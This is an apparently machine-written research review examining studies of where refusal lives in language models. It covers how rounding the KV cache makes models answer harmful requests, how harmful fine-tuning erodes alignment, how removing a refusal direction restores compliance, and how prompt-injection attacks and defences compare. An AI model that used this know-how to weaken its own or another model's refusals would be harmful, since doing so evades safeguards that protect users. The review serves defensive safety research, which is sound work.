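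Guda also found that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions with the most variation, and treats this near-perpendicularity as surprising. The angle alone is weak evidence of a special arrangement, because random directions in a 4,096-channel stream are also nearly perpendicular, typically about 89 degrees apart.

Even if the pattern holds up, it is not evidence about which channels a model uses, because rotating the whole network would rotate the output vectors along with the activations and leave every angle and effect the same. Oskin notes one exception to this argument, an output matrix that the optimizer is not allowed to change. Such a matrix ties certain directions to certain words, but each direction may still use thousands of channels. A refusal direction could likewise be closely tied to the words of a refusal without favouring any channel.

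## Do safety-relevant channels coincide with outlier channels?

Safety-relevant channels and outlier channels probably overlap only in part, and the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from an experiment that coarsely rounded the attention keys and values in single layers of eleven chat models. The models then complied with some harmful requests they had refused before. Giving each channel its own rounding scale prevented 40 to 100 per cent of these failures. Because a shared scale does the most damage to channels that are not outliers, this suggests that refusal depends heavily on those channels.

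The main measure is only indirect evidence of where the important channels are, because it is based on the model's behaviour and doesn't identify the channels themselves. Several of its values are based on three or four prompts. It also covers the channels of key and value vectors, not those of the residual stream, where researchers measure refusal directions.

### Rounding stored keys and values

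As it generates text, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, so developers often round its numbers to a few bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the keys and values without changing the weights, then counted how many previously refused requests the model now answered. Another model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of 200 responses.

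On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, rounding the whole cache to 4 bits removed 90.3 per cent of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, 15.2 per cent in Mistral-7B and 0.2 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Rounding it to 2 bits removed 91.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals.

Xu and colleagues stress the Mistral result because the model's perplexity rose by only 3 per cent, too little to reveal a problem. But their measure counts the refusals lost after rounding and ignores those gained. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests before rounding and 322 after, losing 50 refusals and gaining 44. Rounding seems to have changed responses to borderline requests in both directions more than it made the model compliant.

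Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits and about 45,000 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, WildGuard also classified 97.2 per cent of the model's answers to safe requests as refusals. A model in this state can barely write text, so its lost refusals are weak evidence about refusal in particular.

### Per-Channel Reduction

To find out which channels matter, Xu and colleagues rounded the same layer in two ways: with one shared scale, which the widest channel sets, and with a separate scale for each channel. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) is the share of lost refusals that separate scales save:

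PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale)

If a shared scale costs 33 refusals and separate scales cost 15, PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5 per cent.

A short derivation connects this to outliers. Rounding to b bits divides a range R into 2ᵇ − 1 steps:

step = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the average squared rounding error is step²/12. With a shared scale, every channel has the error that belongs to the widest range, R. With separate scales, channel c has the error that belongs to its own range, R_c. Dividing one error by the other cancels the number of bits. For the channels that refusal depends on, separate scales therefore remove this share of the squared error:

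PCR (for error) = 1 − (average of R_c² over the safety channels) / R²

If the widest channel has a range of 100 and the safety channels have a range of 5, the result is 1 − 25/10,000 = 0.9975. It falls to 1 − 8,100/10,000 = 0.19 if the safety channels have a range of 90.

Xu and colleagues call the case with narrow safety channels "outlier-crushes-safety". At 3 bits the shared step is 100/7, or about 14.3, so a channel with a range of 5 fits inside one step and its signal disappears. Separate scales restore the signal. In the other case, "outlier-as-safety", the safety channels are outliers. Their own step would be 12.9, only slightly finer than the shared one, so separate scales barely help. The model can still lose refusals, because seven steps may be too few for any channel.

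The formula relies on values being spread evenly over each step. This is false for a channel whose values span less than one step, but it makes little difference. If the shared scale rounds every value in such a channel to the channel's average, separate scales at 3 bits cut its squared error by a factor of 49, which gives a PCR of 0.98 instead of the formula's 0.9975.

Constant offsets are a bigger problem. The rounding in this test uses a scale but no offset, so the step size depends on the largest absolute value. A channel that moves between 95 and 100 has a range of only 5, but its scale has to reach 100. Giving the channel its own scale, also without an offset, leaves the steps as coarse as they were with the shared scale. The formula would give 0.9975 for such a channel, when the true benefit is about zero.

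A layer can also have a low PCR without any outliers. If every channel in a layer has a range of 50, the average of R_c² equals R² and the formula gives zero. A model trained to avoid outliers, such as Park and colleagues' outlier-safe model, could therefore score as low as a model whose refusal behaviour sits in its outliers. Anyone who uses PCR to compare optimizers or architectures would need to measure the outliers separately.

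### The eleven models

Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, found the layer where this reduced refusals the most, and computed PCR there. They mostly used their own set of 63 harmful requests, requests for private information and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). They report percentages, which we can convert to numbers of prompts.

| Model | Layer (from 0) | Lost with shared scale | Lost with separate scales | PCR |
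|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 33 of 48 | 15 | 54.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4 | 27 of 52 | 2 | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 16 of 48 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 13 of 38 | 3 | 76.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 10 of 51 | 3 | 70.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 12 | 9 of 46 | 4 | 55.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 8 of 34 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 | 5 of 34 | 3 | 40.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 | 4 of 48 | 1 | 75.0% |
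| Yi-1.5-34B | 27 | 4 of 46 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 3 of 56 | 0 | 100% |

For Mixtral, their main results give 88.9 per cent, which comes from AdvBench instead of these prompts.

Xu and colleagues take a PCR below 30 per cent as the sign that outliers carry the safety signal. They derived this possibility from the formula, and none of their eleven models scored that low. They still put Qwen-2.5-7B in this category when they discuss rotation, although its score of 54.5 per cent falls in their middle range.

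Many of these values are fragile. Gemma's perfect score rests on only three prompts. If separate scales had a 50 per cent chance of saving each one, they would save all three one time in eight. Xu and colleagues drew many random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts, the number they recommend for the test. The middle 90 per cent of the resulting values for Mistral-7B ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

With more prompts, the lowest scores rise. On AdvBench, Mixtral goes from 40 to 88.9 per cent and Yi-1.5-9B from 50 to 89.9. Qwen-2.5-7B reaches 74.2 per cent when only layer 0 is rounded coarsely, but 51.5 per cent in another AdvBench test, which also supplied the new Yi figure. That test probably rounded more than one layer, since LLaMA-3.1-8B lost all its refusals there but only 3.1 per cent when its most sensitive layer was rounded alone. Most of the apparent overlap outside Qwen-2.5-7B may therefore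 be an effect of small samples.

The sensitive layers are often earlier than the middle layers where steering works best. Refusal is not necessarily computed in these early layers, because an error there affects every later layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving layers 0 and 1 unrounded while rounding the rest to 4 bits reduced the losses on AdvBench from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent.

In Yi-1.5-9B the damage looks much more spread out. For 33 of its 48 layers, rounding that layer alone reduced refusals on the 63 prompts by more than a tenth. But the model had refused only 34 of those prompts, so losing four refusals was enough to exceed a tenth. On AdvBench, rounding a single layer never reduced refusals by more than 5.9 per cent.

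### Rounding only the outliers

A more direct test is to round the values in some channels and leave the others exact. Xu and colleagues ran this test on two models using AdvBench, defining outliers as the 5 per cent of channels with the largest activations.

| Channels rounded to 3 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 0 | Mistral-7B, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All, shared scale | 82.9% lost | 22.3% lost |
| All, separate scales | 21.4% | 6.7% |
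| Outliers only | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| All except outliers | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Random 50% | 49.3% | 10.4% |
| Smallest 50% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

Rounding everything except the outliers caused most of the damage in both models. This is better evidence than PCR that refusal also depends on non-outlier channels, even in Qwen-2.5-7B, the supposed example of overlap.

Rounding the outlier channels still did more harm than rounding an equal number of random channels. But channels with large values usually get larger rounding errors, so the outliers would have done more harm even if refusal used every channel equally. A fairer test would disturb each group of channels by the same amount and then count the lost refusals.

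The interpretation of the 75.1 per cent figure depends on how the rounding scale was set. If the rounding kept the scale of the full vector, the damage came from outliers making the step size too coarse for the other channels, as Xu and colleagues argue. If it instead fitted a new scale to the remaining channels, the top 5 per cent no longer affected the step size, and most of the damage happened without them. The main problem would then be either coarse rounding itself or large channels just below the 5 per cent cut-off.

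### Other reasons for a low score

PCR counts flipped decisions, while the formula describes rounding error, and the two can differ a lot. Xu and colleagues model a refusal as a score that exceeds a threshold by some margin. Rounding adds bell-curve noise, and the refusal flips if the noise cancels the margin:

chance of a flip = Φ(−margin / noise)

Here noise is a standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

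Suppose separate scales reduce the noise from 10 to 2, which removes 96 per cent of the squared error. With a margin of 1, the chance of a flip falls from 46 to 31 per cent, so PCR is 33 per cent. With a margin of 4, it falls from 34 to 2 per cent, so PCR is 93 per cent. The channels and their ranges are the same in both cases, so a low PCR may mean only that the model was already close to complying.

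Garbled text also distorts the refusal count. The people who checked WildGuard counted nonsense that didn't help with the request as a refusal, and WildGuard appears to do the same. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 18 refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded only its keys to 3 bits, but 8 when they rounded its values too. They examined 16 prompts where the keys-only version complied and the other didn't. The keys-only version's answers were fairly fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, while the other version produced about 76 characters, much of it garbled.

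A more damaged model can therefore score as safer. This may be why Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits but only 80.2 per cent at 2 bits. On the smaller prompt set, rounding the first four layers of Mistral-7B removed 81.6 per cent of its refusals, while rounding all 32 removed 60.5 per cent. When a shared scale garbles the output, both the count of lost refusals and PCR are too low.

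### Other ways of rounding

If PCR measures overlap, it should predict which models benefit from methods that limit the effect of outliers. Xu and colleagues tried two such methods. KIVI, an existing method for compressing the cache, gives each key channel its own scale and rounds values in small groups. The other method spreads each outlier over many channels by rotating the keys and values before rounding, as *QuaRot* does.

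| Model | PCR | Lost at 2 bits, plain | With KIVI | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 85.3% | 66.4% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 80.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% | not tested |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 42.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 98.0% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 92.4% |
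| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 83.1% | 47.5% | not tested |

PCR barely predicts how much KIVI helps. The rank correlation between PCR and the share of refusals recovered is about 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. DeepSeek-7B is the main exception, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.5, but that leaves only seven models. KIVI reduced the losses in all eight models. Xu and colleagues point out that PCR predicted the right direction for each one, but always predicting an improvement would have done equally well.

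Results are similar when groups of 64 neighbouring channels share a scale. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B have nearly the same PCR on the small prompt set. Group scales reduced Yi's losses on AdvBench from 19.9 to 5.4 per cent at 3 bits, but Qwen's only from 90.3 to 88.2 per cent at 4 bits.

The strongest evidence for PCR comes from rotation. In the runs made for that comparison, rotation cut Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 91.7 per cent to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2 to 92.4 per cent. Ranking the four models by the effect of rotation gives the same order as ranking them by PCR, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Xu and colleagues explain that rotation helps when safety lies outside the outlier channels and hurts when it lies in them, because it then dilutes the channels that carry the safety signal.

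The explanation for Qwen doesn't follow from their formula. Rotation itself loses no information. If it shrinks the widest range, as it normally does when there are outliers, the rounding steps become finer for every channel, including the former outliers. The error along a safety direction should then fall wherever that direction lies. At 4 bits, rotation reduced Qwen's losses from 90.3 to 78.6 per cent, the largest improvement of the four models.

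The 2-bit result for Qwen is weak evidence that refusal sits in outlier channels, because it compares two badly damaged models. Qwen's perplexity was about 53,000 even without rotation. Gemma's recovery is more informative, because KIVI, a different method, restored the same model almost as completely. But a model that refused every request would also lose no refusals, so it would help to know how the rotated Gemma answers safe requests.

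Xu and colleagues also tried their procedure on OLMo-2-7B, from a model family they had not used before. Layer 13 was the most sensitive, with 6 of 56 refusals lost, one more than layer 11. Separate scales restored all six, for a PCR of 100 per cent, so the procedure recommended group scales. These reduced the losses from 64.3 to 1.8 per cent on the 63 prompts and from 58 per cent to zero on 200 AdvBench prompts. The repair clearly works in this model, but it is a less demanding test of the diagnosis, because the procedure also recommends group scales for nine of the eleven original models.

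### Does the architecture decide the overlap?

PCR differs widely between models of different sizes in the same family. Qwen-2.5 scores 54.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 92.6 per cent at 72 billion, while Yi-1.5 scores 50 per cent at 9 billion and 100 per cent at 34 billion. These differences don't support Xu and colleagues' description of PCR as capturing a property of the architecture.

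The Yi difference may be noise. With separate scales, 4 of 8 lost refusals stayed lost in the smaller model and 0 of 4 in the larger one. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur about one time in seven. The two models' AdvBench scores are nearly the same, at 89.9 and 94.8 per cent.

The difference between the Qwen models is harder to dismiss. The smaller model still loses 15 of 33 refusals, while the larger one loses 2 of 27. They share a developer and a basic design but differ in width and depth, so the basic design does not determine the score. The cause might be size, the random seed, or something else about the training runs.

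PCR doesn't depend on how the channels are numbered, so a training recipe could in principle determine it. Testing this would mean training one architecture several times with different seeds and optimizers, then measuring PCR and the range of each key channel. Xu and colleagues did not train any models. Rounding is a controlled intervention within each model, but their comparison between models is only correlational. At most, their results suggest that PCR reflects something about the finished model, not just the rounding method used to measure it.

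### Key channels are not residual channels

Most of the damage comes from rounding the keys. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, rounding only the keys removed 92.2 per cent of refusals, while rounding only the values removed 0.6 per cent. In Mistral-7B the losses were closer, at 11.6 and 8.8 per cent. Keys determine which tokens a head attends to, so a key channel that matters for refusal may just help the model find the relevant part of the request. Many other tasks would need the same channel. Rounding Qwen's cache to 6 bits also reduced the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction, from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent.

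Outliers in the keys also have causes separate from those in the residual stream, since rotary encoding treats key channels unequally by design. Each key channel mixes all the residual channels, so a refusal direction spread across the residual stream could feed a single key channel, while a direction confined to one residual channel could feed hundreds. We therefore can't infer from overlap in the keys whether a direction is concentrated in a few residual channels.

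Xu and colleagues tried to connect the two spaces by measuring how much of the cache's rounding error lay along a refusal direction. They computed the direction as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, at layer 0 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 3 of Mistral-7B. The error along it was 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of 8.2.

Most of that ratio comes from the size of the errors. The total error was 131.7 in Qwen and 29.2 in Mistral, and the part along the refusal direction was 5.7 per cent of the total in Qwen and 3.1 per cent in Mistral. The comparison also needs a mapping between key vectors and the residual stream, because key vectors usually have fewer channels, and their description of the probe doesn't include one. Layer 0 is also an odd place to look for refusal. They measured at the last token of the prompt, which is normally the same template token for every request, so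 any difference between requests there comes from a single layer of processing.

They claim more broadly that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the representation as a whole. The argument compares the average squared signal per dimension in the safety subspace with the average over all dimensions. If the first is a hundredth of the second, the safety signal is 100 times weaker relative to the same rounding noise. They chose ratios of a hundredth to a thousandth because these would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal, and did not measure the ratio in any model.

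### Other studies of rounding and safety

Rounding a model's weights and activations gives some independent evidence. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both to 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Without rotation, three chat models' scores fell from between 50 and 69 per cent to about 36 or 37 per cent. Rotating first, as in *QuaRot*, recovered most of the loss, though less than on a set of general tasks.

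| Model | Share of lost safety score regained | Share of lost general score regained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen2-7B | 87% | 92% |

Outliers therefore caused much of the safety loss, as they caused much of the general loss. The remaining gap could mean that safety depends on something rotation doesn't protect, but the two columns use different tests, and SafetyBench measures answers to questions about safety rather than refusals. Wee and colleagues narrowed the gap by choosing rotations and scales that keep the rounded model close to the aligned model and push it away from the base model. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, their method scored 60.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 for the best method that did not use the base model and 62.6 for the unrounded model. In Qwen2-7B, the gain was only 0.3 points.

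Safety can also suffer when only the weights are rounded, so that activation outliers cannot set the rounding scale. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Jagged Robustness*. With plain 4-bit rounding, the model complied with 57 of 300 unsafe requests, up from 44. With AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply large activations, it complied with 33.

We would expect this if refusal relied on channels with large activations. But AWQ reduces rounding error in general, and the model followed ordinary instructions less well with AWQ than with plain 4-bit rounding (77.7 against 82.3 per cent), so the two methods differ in more than their treatment of refusal. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also produced broken text. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent under 4-bit rounding, but Agnihotri and colleagues found that the share of its answers that were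 repetitive and incoherent also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent.

Safety can even improve when a model is rounded. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on datasets, most of which included some harmful examples, and its average rate of harmful answers rose to 37.3 per cent. They then rounded the model to 8 bits, using scales trained to push the activations of harmful requests away from those of harmless ones, and the rate fell to 7.6 per cent. The drop came from the trained scales rather than the rounding itself, so it is not evidence about outliers.

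Researchers could use Tan and colleagues' method to test for overlap directly. For each layer, Tan and colleagues train a sparse classifier, one that favours using few channels, to separate harmful from harmless requests. Researchers could count how many of the channels it selects are also outlier channels in that layer. They would need to standardize the channels first and leave out the first token's massive activations, because the classifier works on averages over all tokens.

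## Do attention sinks play a part in alignment behaviour?

Attention sinks are not necessary for alignment behaviour, because models without attention layers also learn to refuse harmful requests. In ordinary transformers, heads that attend to the sink more during harmful answers than during refusals seem to contribute to harmful behaviour, and a training penalty on that difference helps preserve refusal during fine-tuning. But the sink itself may not be the cause, since a similar penalty that ignores sinks gives most of the benefit.

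### Sink divergence

Some companies let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the alignment. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this damage in the attention heads.

They take the sink to be the token that receives the most attention across all heads. A head's sink value is the average share of attention that the other tokens give to that token. They then compare two sets of text, both of which begin with harmful requests:

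sink divergence = (sink value with harmful answers) − (sink value with refusals)

A head that gives the sink 62 per cent of its attention in the first set and 57 per cent in the second has a sink divergence of +0.05.

About half of the heads have a positive divergence and half a negative one. This split does little to support the measure, because a difference unrelated to harm could also produce it. The main evidence for the measure comes from two other observations.

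More harmful training data leaves more heads with a positive divergence. Under Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between the customer's data and alignment data, the number rose from 553 to 580 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads (54 to 57 per cent) as the harmful share of the data went from zero to a half. The model also became more harmful. Liu and colleagues argue that the two trends are causally connected, but the harmful data could have caused each of them separately.

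The second observation comes from disabling heads by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling heads with a positive divergence made the fine-tuned model less harmful, and disabling heads with a negative divergence made it more harmful. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the heading, the caption and the later argument all support this reading.) General damage to the model can't easily explain effects in opposite directions, so the sign of a head's divergence does seem related to what the head does. But zeroing a head removes its entire output, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of its attention to the sink.

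The length of the answers could also affect the measure. Suppose a head puts 50 per cent of its attention on the sink at request tokens and 90 per cent at answer tokens, regardless of the answer's content. With a 50-token request, a 50-token refusal gives a sink value of 0.7 and a 150-token harmful answer gives 0.8. The head would have a divergence of +0.1 because of the difference in length alone.

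### Training against sink divergence

Surgery, the defence that Liu and colleagues built on this measure, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, sink divergence)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the paper mostly uses 300. Heads with a negative divergence add nothing to the penalty. Besides the customer's data, the trainer needs a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals at each step, which it uses only to measure attention.

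In the main experiment, the customer's data had 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier judged unsafe when the model was given new harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Model | Harmful score, no defence | Best of six other defences | Surgery | Maths accuracy, no defence | Maths accuracy, Surgery |
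|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The results also held for other harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, Surgery lowered the harmful score from 28.8 to 9.5 on HarmBench and from 30.9 to 13.0 on SorryBench, while the best scores from other defences were 20.8 and 22.5. Surgery also worked when the customer's task was classifying film reviews or news articles. It did poorly when the learning rate was ten times higher, with a harmful score of 23.3 and maths accuracy of only 6.2 per cent.

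The penalty seems to do more than stop the model from learning harmful patterns. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the harmful score was 5.5 with Surgery and 15.1 without it. With a tenth of the usual learning rate, which leaves the model closer to its starting point, the scores were 1.5 and 14.8. The penalty probably makes the model refuse more than it did before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the model also started refusing harmless requests.

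### Does the sink cause the effect or mark it?

The best evidence on this question is a comparison in the paper's appendix. Liu and colleagues replaced the sink value with the size of a head's activation, so the penalty applied to heads with larger activations on harmful answers than on refusals. The two measures put 508 heads into different groups, almost exactly half of Llama 3 8B's heads, as we would expect from two unrelated ways of dividing them evenly.

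At its best settings, the new penalty still brought the harmful score down to 9.4 in Llama and 11.6 in Gemma, compared with 8.9 and 8.2 for Surgery. If the sign of the sink divergence picked out the heads that learn harmful behaviour, a penalty that starts from such a different set of heads should do much worse. Perhaps any penalty that treats harmful answers and refusals differently, in the right direction, gives the model some extra safety training. Surgery does have an advantage in Gemma, although the new penalty left that model with better maths accuracy (81.0 per cent against 77.1).

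Surgery's results also fit poorly with the idea that a head attends to the sink to do nothing. If that were so, a head with a positive divergence would be less active during harmful answers than during refusals, and disabling it should, if anything, weaken refusals. Liu and colleagues instead found that disabling such heads made the model safer. So either these heads get something from the sink that affects the output, or their sink divergence is a side effect of some other change.

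Work on refusal gives little support to the idea that attention sinks control it. Cheng and colleagues traced how refusal steering vectors affect the output of three models. The most important paths ran mainly through the values, the feed-forward blocks and the output matrix, and almost none ran through the attention queries or keys, which determine how much attention the sink gets. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a similar split, in which attention supplies the information that a request is harmful and the feed-forward blocks write the refusal, mostly in late layers as the answer begins. A sink could still affect how attention supplies that information.

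Researchers don't need to look at sinks to find heads that work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds them in reasoning models by applying a refusal classifier to each head's output. Attention to sinks can also be a useful signal even if it has no causal effect. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on sink scores alone to detect made-up answers.

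A direct test would weaken the sink only in the heads with a positive divergence, leave the rest of each head intact, and check whether the model becomes less harmful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) suggests a way to weaken it. In multimodal models, zeroing the single largest channel of the sink's key vectors greatly reduced attention to the sink.

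### Catch, tag, release

A sink could influence behaviour if its value vector carries information. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks do this through a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". The sink catches the attention of later tokens. The attention head then copies the sink's value vector to those tokens, giving them a shared component, the tag. The tagged tokens are released back into the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to tell them apart from other tokens.

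They prove that a two-layer model can use this mechanism to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each token has one channel for its number and one for its tag. A number x starts as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. The first layer scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their channels and adding the results, so x gives the separator a score of

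x × 0 + (−1) × (−s) = s

If s is 100, it far exceeds the other scores, so 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to the separator and get a tag of about 99. The numbers 5 and 9 come before the separator and can't attend to it, so their tags are 0. The separator's tag is also 0. The second layer attends equally to all tokens with a large tag and averages their numbers.

In this example the tag is an outlier channel by construction. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. The tag appeared as an outlier channel in these outputs, and similar clusters appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. Most of this evidence is plots of single heads, and clusters in a later layer don't prove that the model uses them.

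They also compared three ways of removing half of the model's weights. OATS, which preserves simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices, kept sinks that the other two methods lost. All three models did about equally well on a knowledge test without worked examples, but the OATS model scored increasingly higher than the others as examples were added to the prompt. We would expect this if tags help a model keep the examples apart. The methods differ in other ways too, so the loss of the sinks may not be the reason for the gap.

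A tag could also explain why classifiers can read a property of a sentence from tokens that come after it. A full stop can carry this information because it attends to the sentence before it, whereas the first token attends only to itself and so has the same value vector in every text. Suppose the full stop's value vector contains +1 along some direction after a true statement and −1 after a false one. A later token that gives the full stop 60 per cent of its attention would receive +0.6 or −0.6 along that direction (ignoring the output matrix), and a classifier could read from that token whether the statement was true.

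In a revised version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), Zhang and colleagues report that tags carry information about whether a statement is true. They also found that the mechanism involved more heads in reasoning models, and that sinks were just as common in models that normalize queries and keys. To show that a model relies on the information in a tag, researchers would still have to remove the tag and check whether the model's answers change.

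The same could happen with refusal. Taking a difference in means removes any tag that is the same in every text, so the tag would have to depend on whether the request is harmful. If such a tag reached the template tokens where Arditi and colleagues measured refusal, part of the refusal direction might be a copy of a sink's value vector, possibly in an outlier channel. None of these studies tested this.

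The tag account seems to contradict *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which found that sinks mainly store surplus attention and may contribute nothing through their value vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this finding applies to the first token, while tags come from later sinks that depend on the text. However, the first token can be made to carry information. *SinkTrack* (2026) wrote information about the context into it, and later tokens still attended to it almost exactly as before.

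The length of the value vector can distinguish the two kinds of sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies vision models, counts a sink as idle if its value vector is at most 0.2 times as long as the average for other tokens, and as broadcasting if it is at least 0.5 times as long. Applying these thresholds to the heads that Surgery identifies would show whether they could be passing on a tag.

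### Models without ordinary sinks

The clearest evidence that refusal doesn't need sinks comes from models without attention. Falcon-Mamba instead carries information between tokens in an internal state that it updates at each step. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a difference-in-means refusal direction in this model. Adding this direction whenever a detector flagged a harmful prompt cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98 to 5 per cent.

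They also used a rotation to map the refusal direction from a transformer into Falcon-Mamba. Removing the mapped direction made Falcon-Mamba comply with harmful requests about as often as removing its own refusal direction did, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker in RWKV-6, another model without attention. A rotation preserves angles but not channels, so two models can share a representation of refusal in this sense and still use completely different channels for it.

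Even in transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan had to estimate the direction from a block's output before it was added to the residual stream. Directions estimated in the residual stream produced broken text, although Arditi and colleagues had used such directions successfully in 13 models. Noise from outlier channels might explain the broken text.

Attention heads in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can use learned sinks instead of using a token as the sink. Zeng and colleagues could still steer 18 persona traits in the model, so it has usable behavioural directions.

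Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested its robustness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has ordinary sinks. They trained another model to write the attacks and compared two defences. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Their own method trains only a small set of gates, which control how much attention each head gives to trusted and untrusted text.

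| Model | Sink | Highest attack success, no defence | With SecAlign | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | learned number | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary token | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Without the defences, both models had very little resistance to attack, and each defence worked about as well in one model as in the other. Learned sinks therefore don't seem to make a model much more or less robust, or prevent this kind of safety training from working. But the models also differ in size, design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sinks. The gates' success shows that changing where heads attend can strongly affect a safety behaviour, even though refusal steering hardly works that way.

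There is less evidence about gated attention. Qwen3-Next, a publicly available chat model, uses it, but there seem to be no published measurements of the model's refusal direction or of how well steering works in it. Developers can evidently align a model that has almost no sinks, but its refusal direction might be in different layers or channels than it would be with ordinary attention. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model with and without gates, give both versions the same alignment training, and compare their refusal directions.

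## Does the optimizer used for alignment training change where the behaviour goes?

Researchers have not shown that it does. The optimizer affects which weights alignment training changes and how many, and one unusual optimizer has made refusal harder to break. But nobody seems to have trained the same behaviour into the same model with two optimizers and compared which layers or channels the behaviour uses.

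The optimizer used for alignment training is a separate factor from the one used for pretraining. Alignment training starts from a model that already has outlier channels and many of the directions that behaviours use. A different alignment optimizer might make the behaviour depend on different existing channels or directions.

### How many weights change

Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Many developers then use either a preference method such as DPO or reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

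Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after supervised fine-tuning and RL, in which they include DPO. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001.

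Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed threshold for judging whether a weight has changed is unreliable, because the spacing between storable numbers grows with their size. Using a relative threshold, they found that RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged | Measured by |
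|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | supervised | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | supervised | 18.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | RL | 68.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
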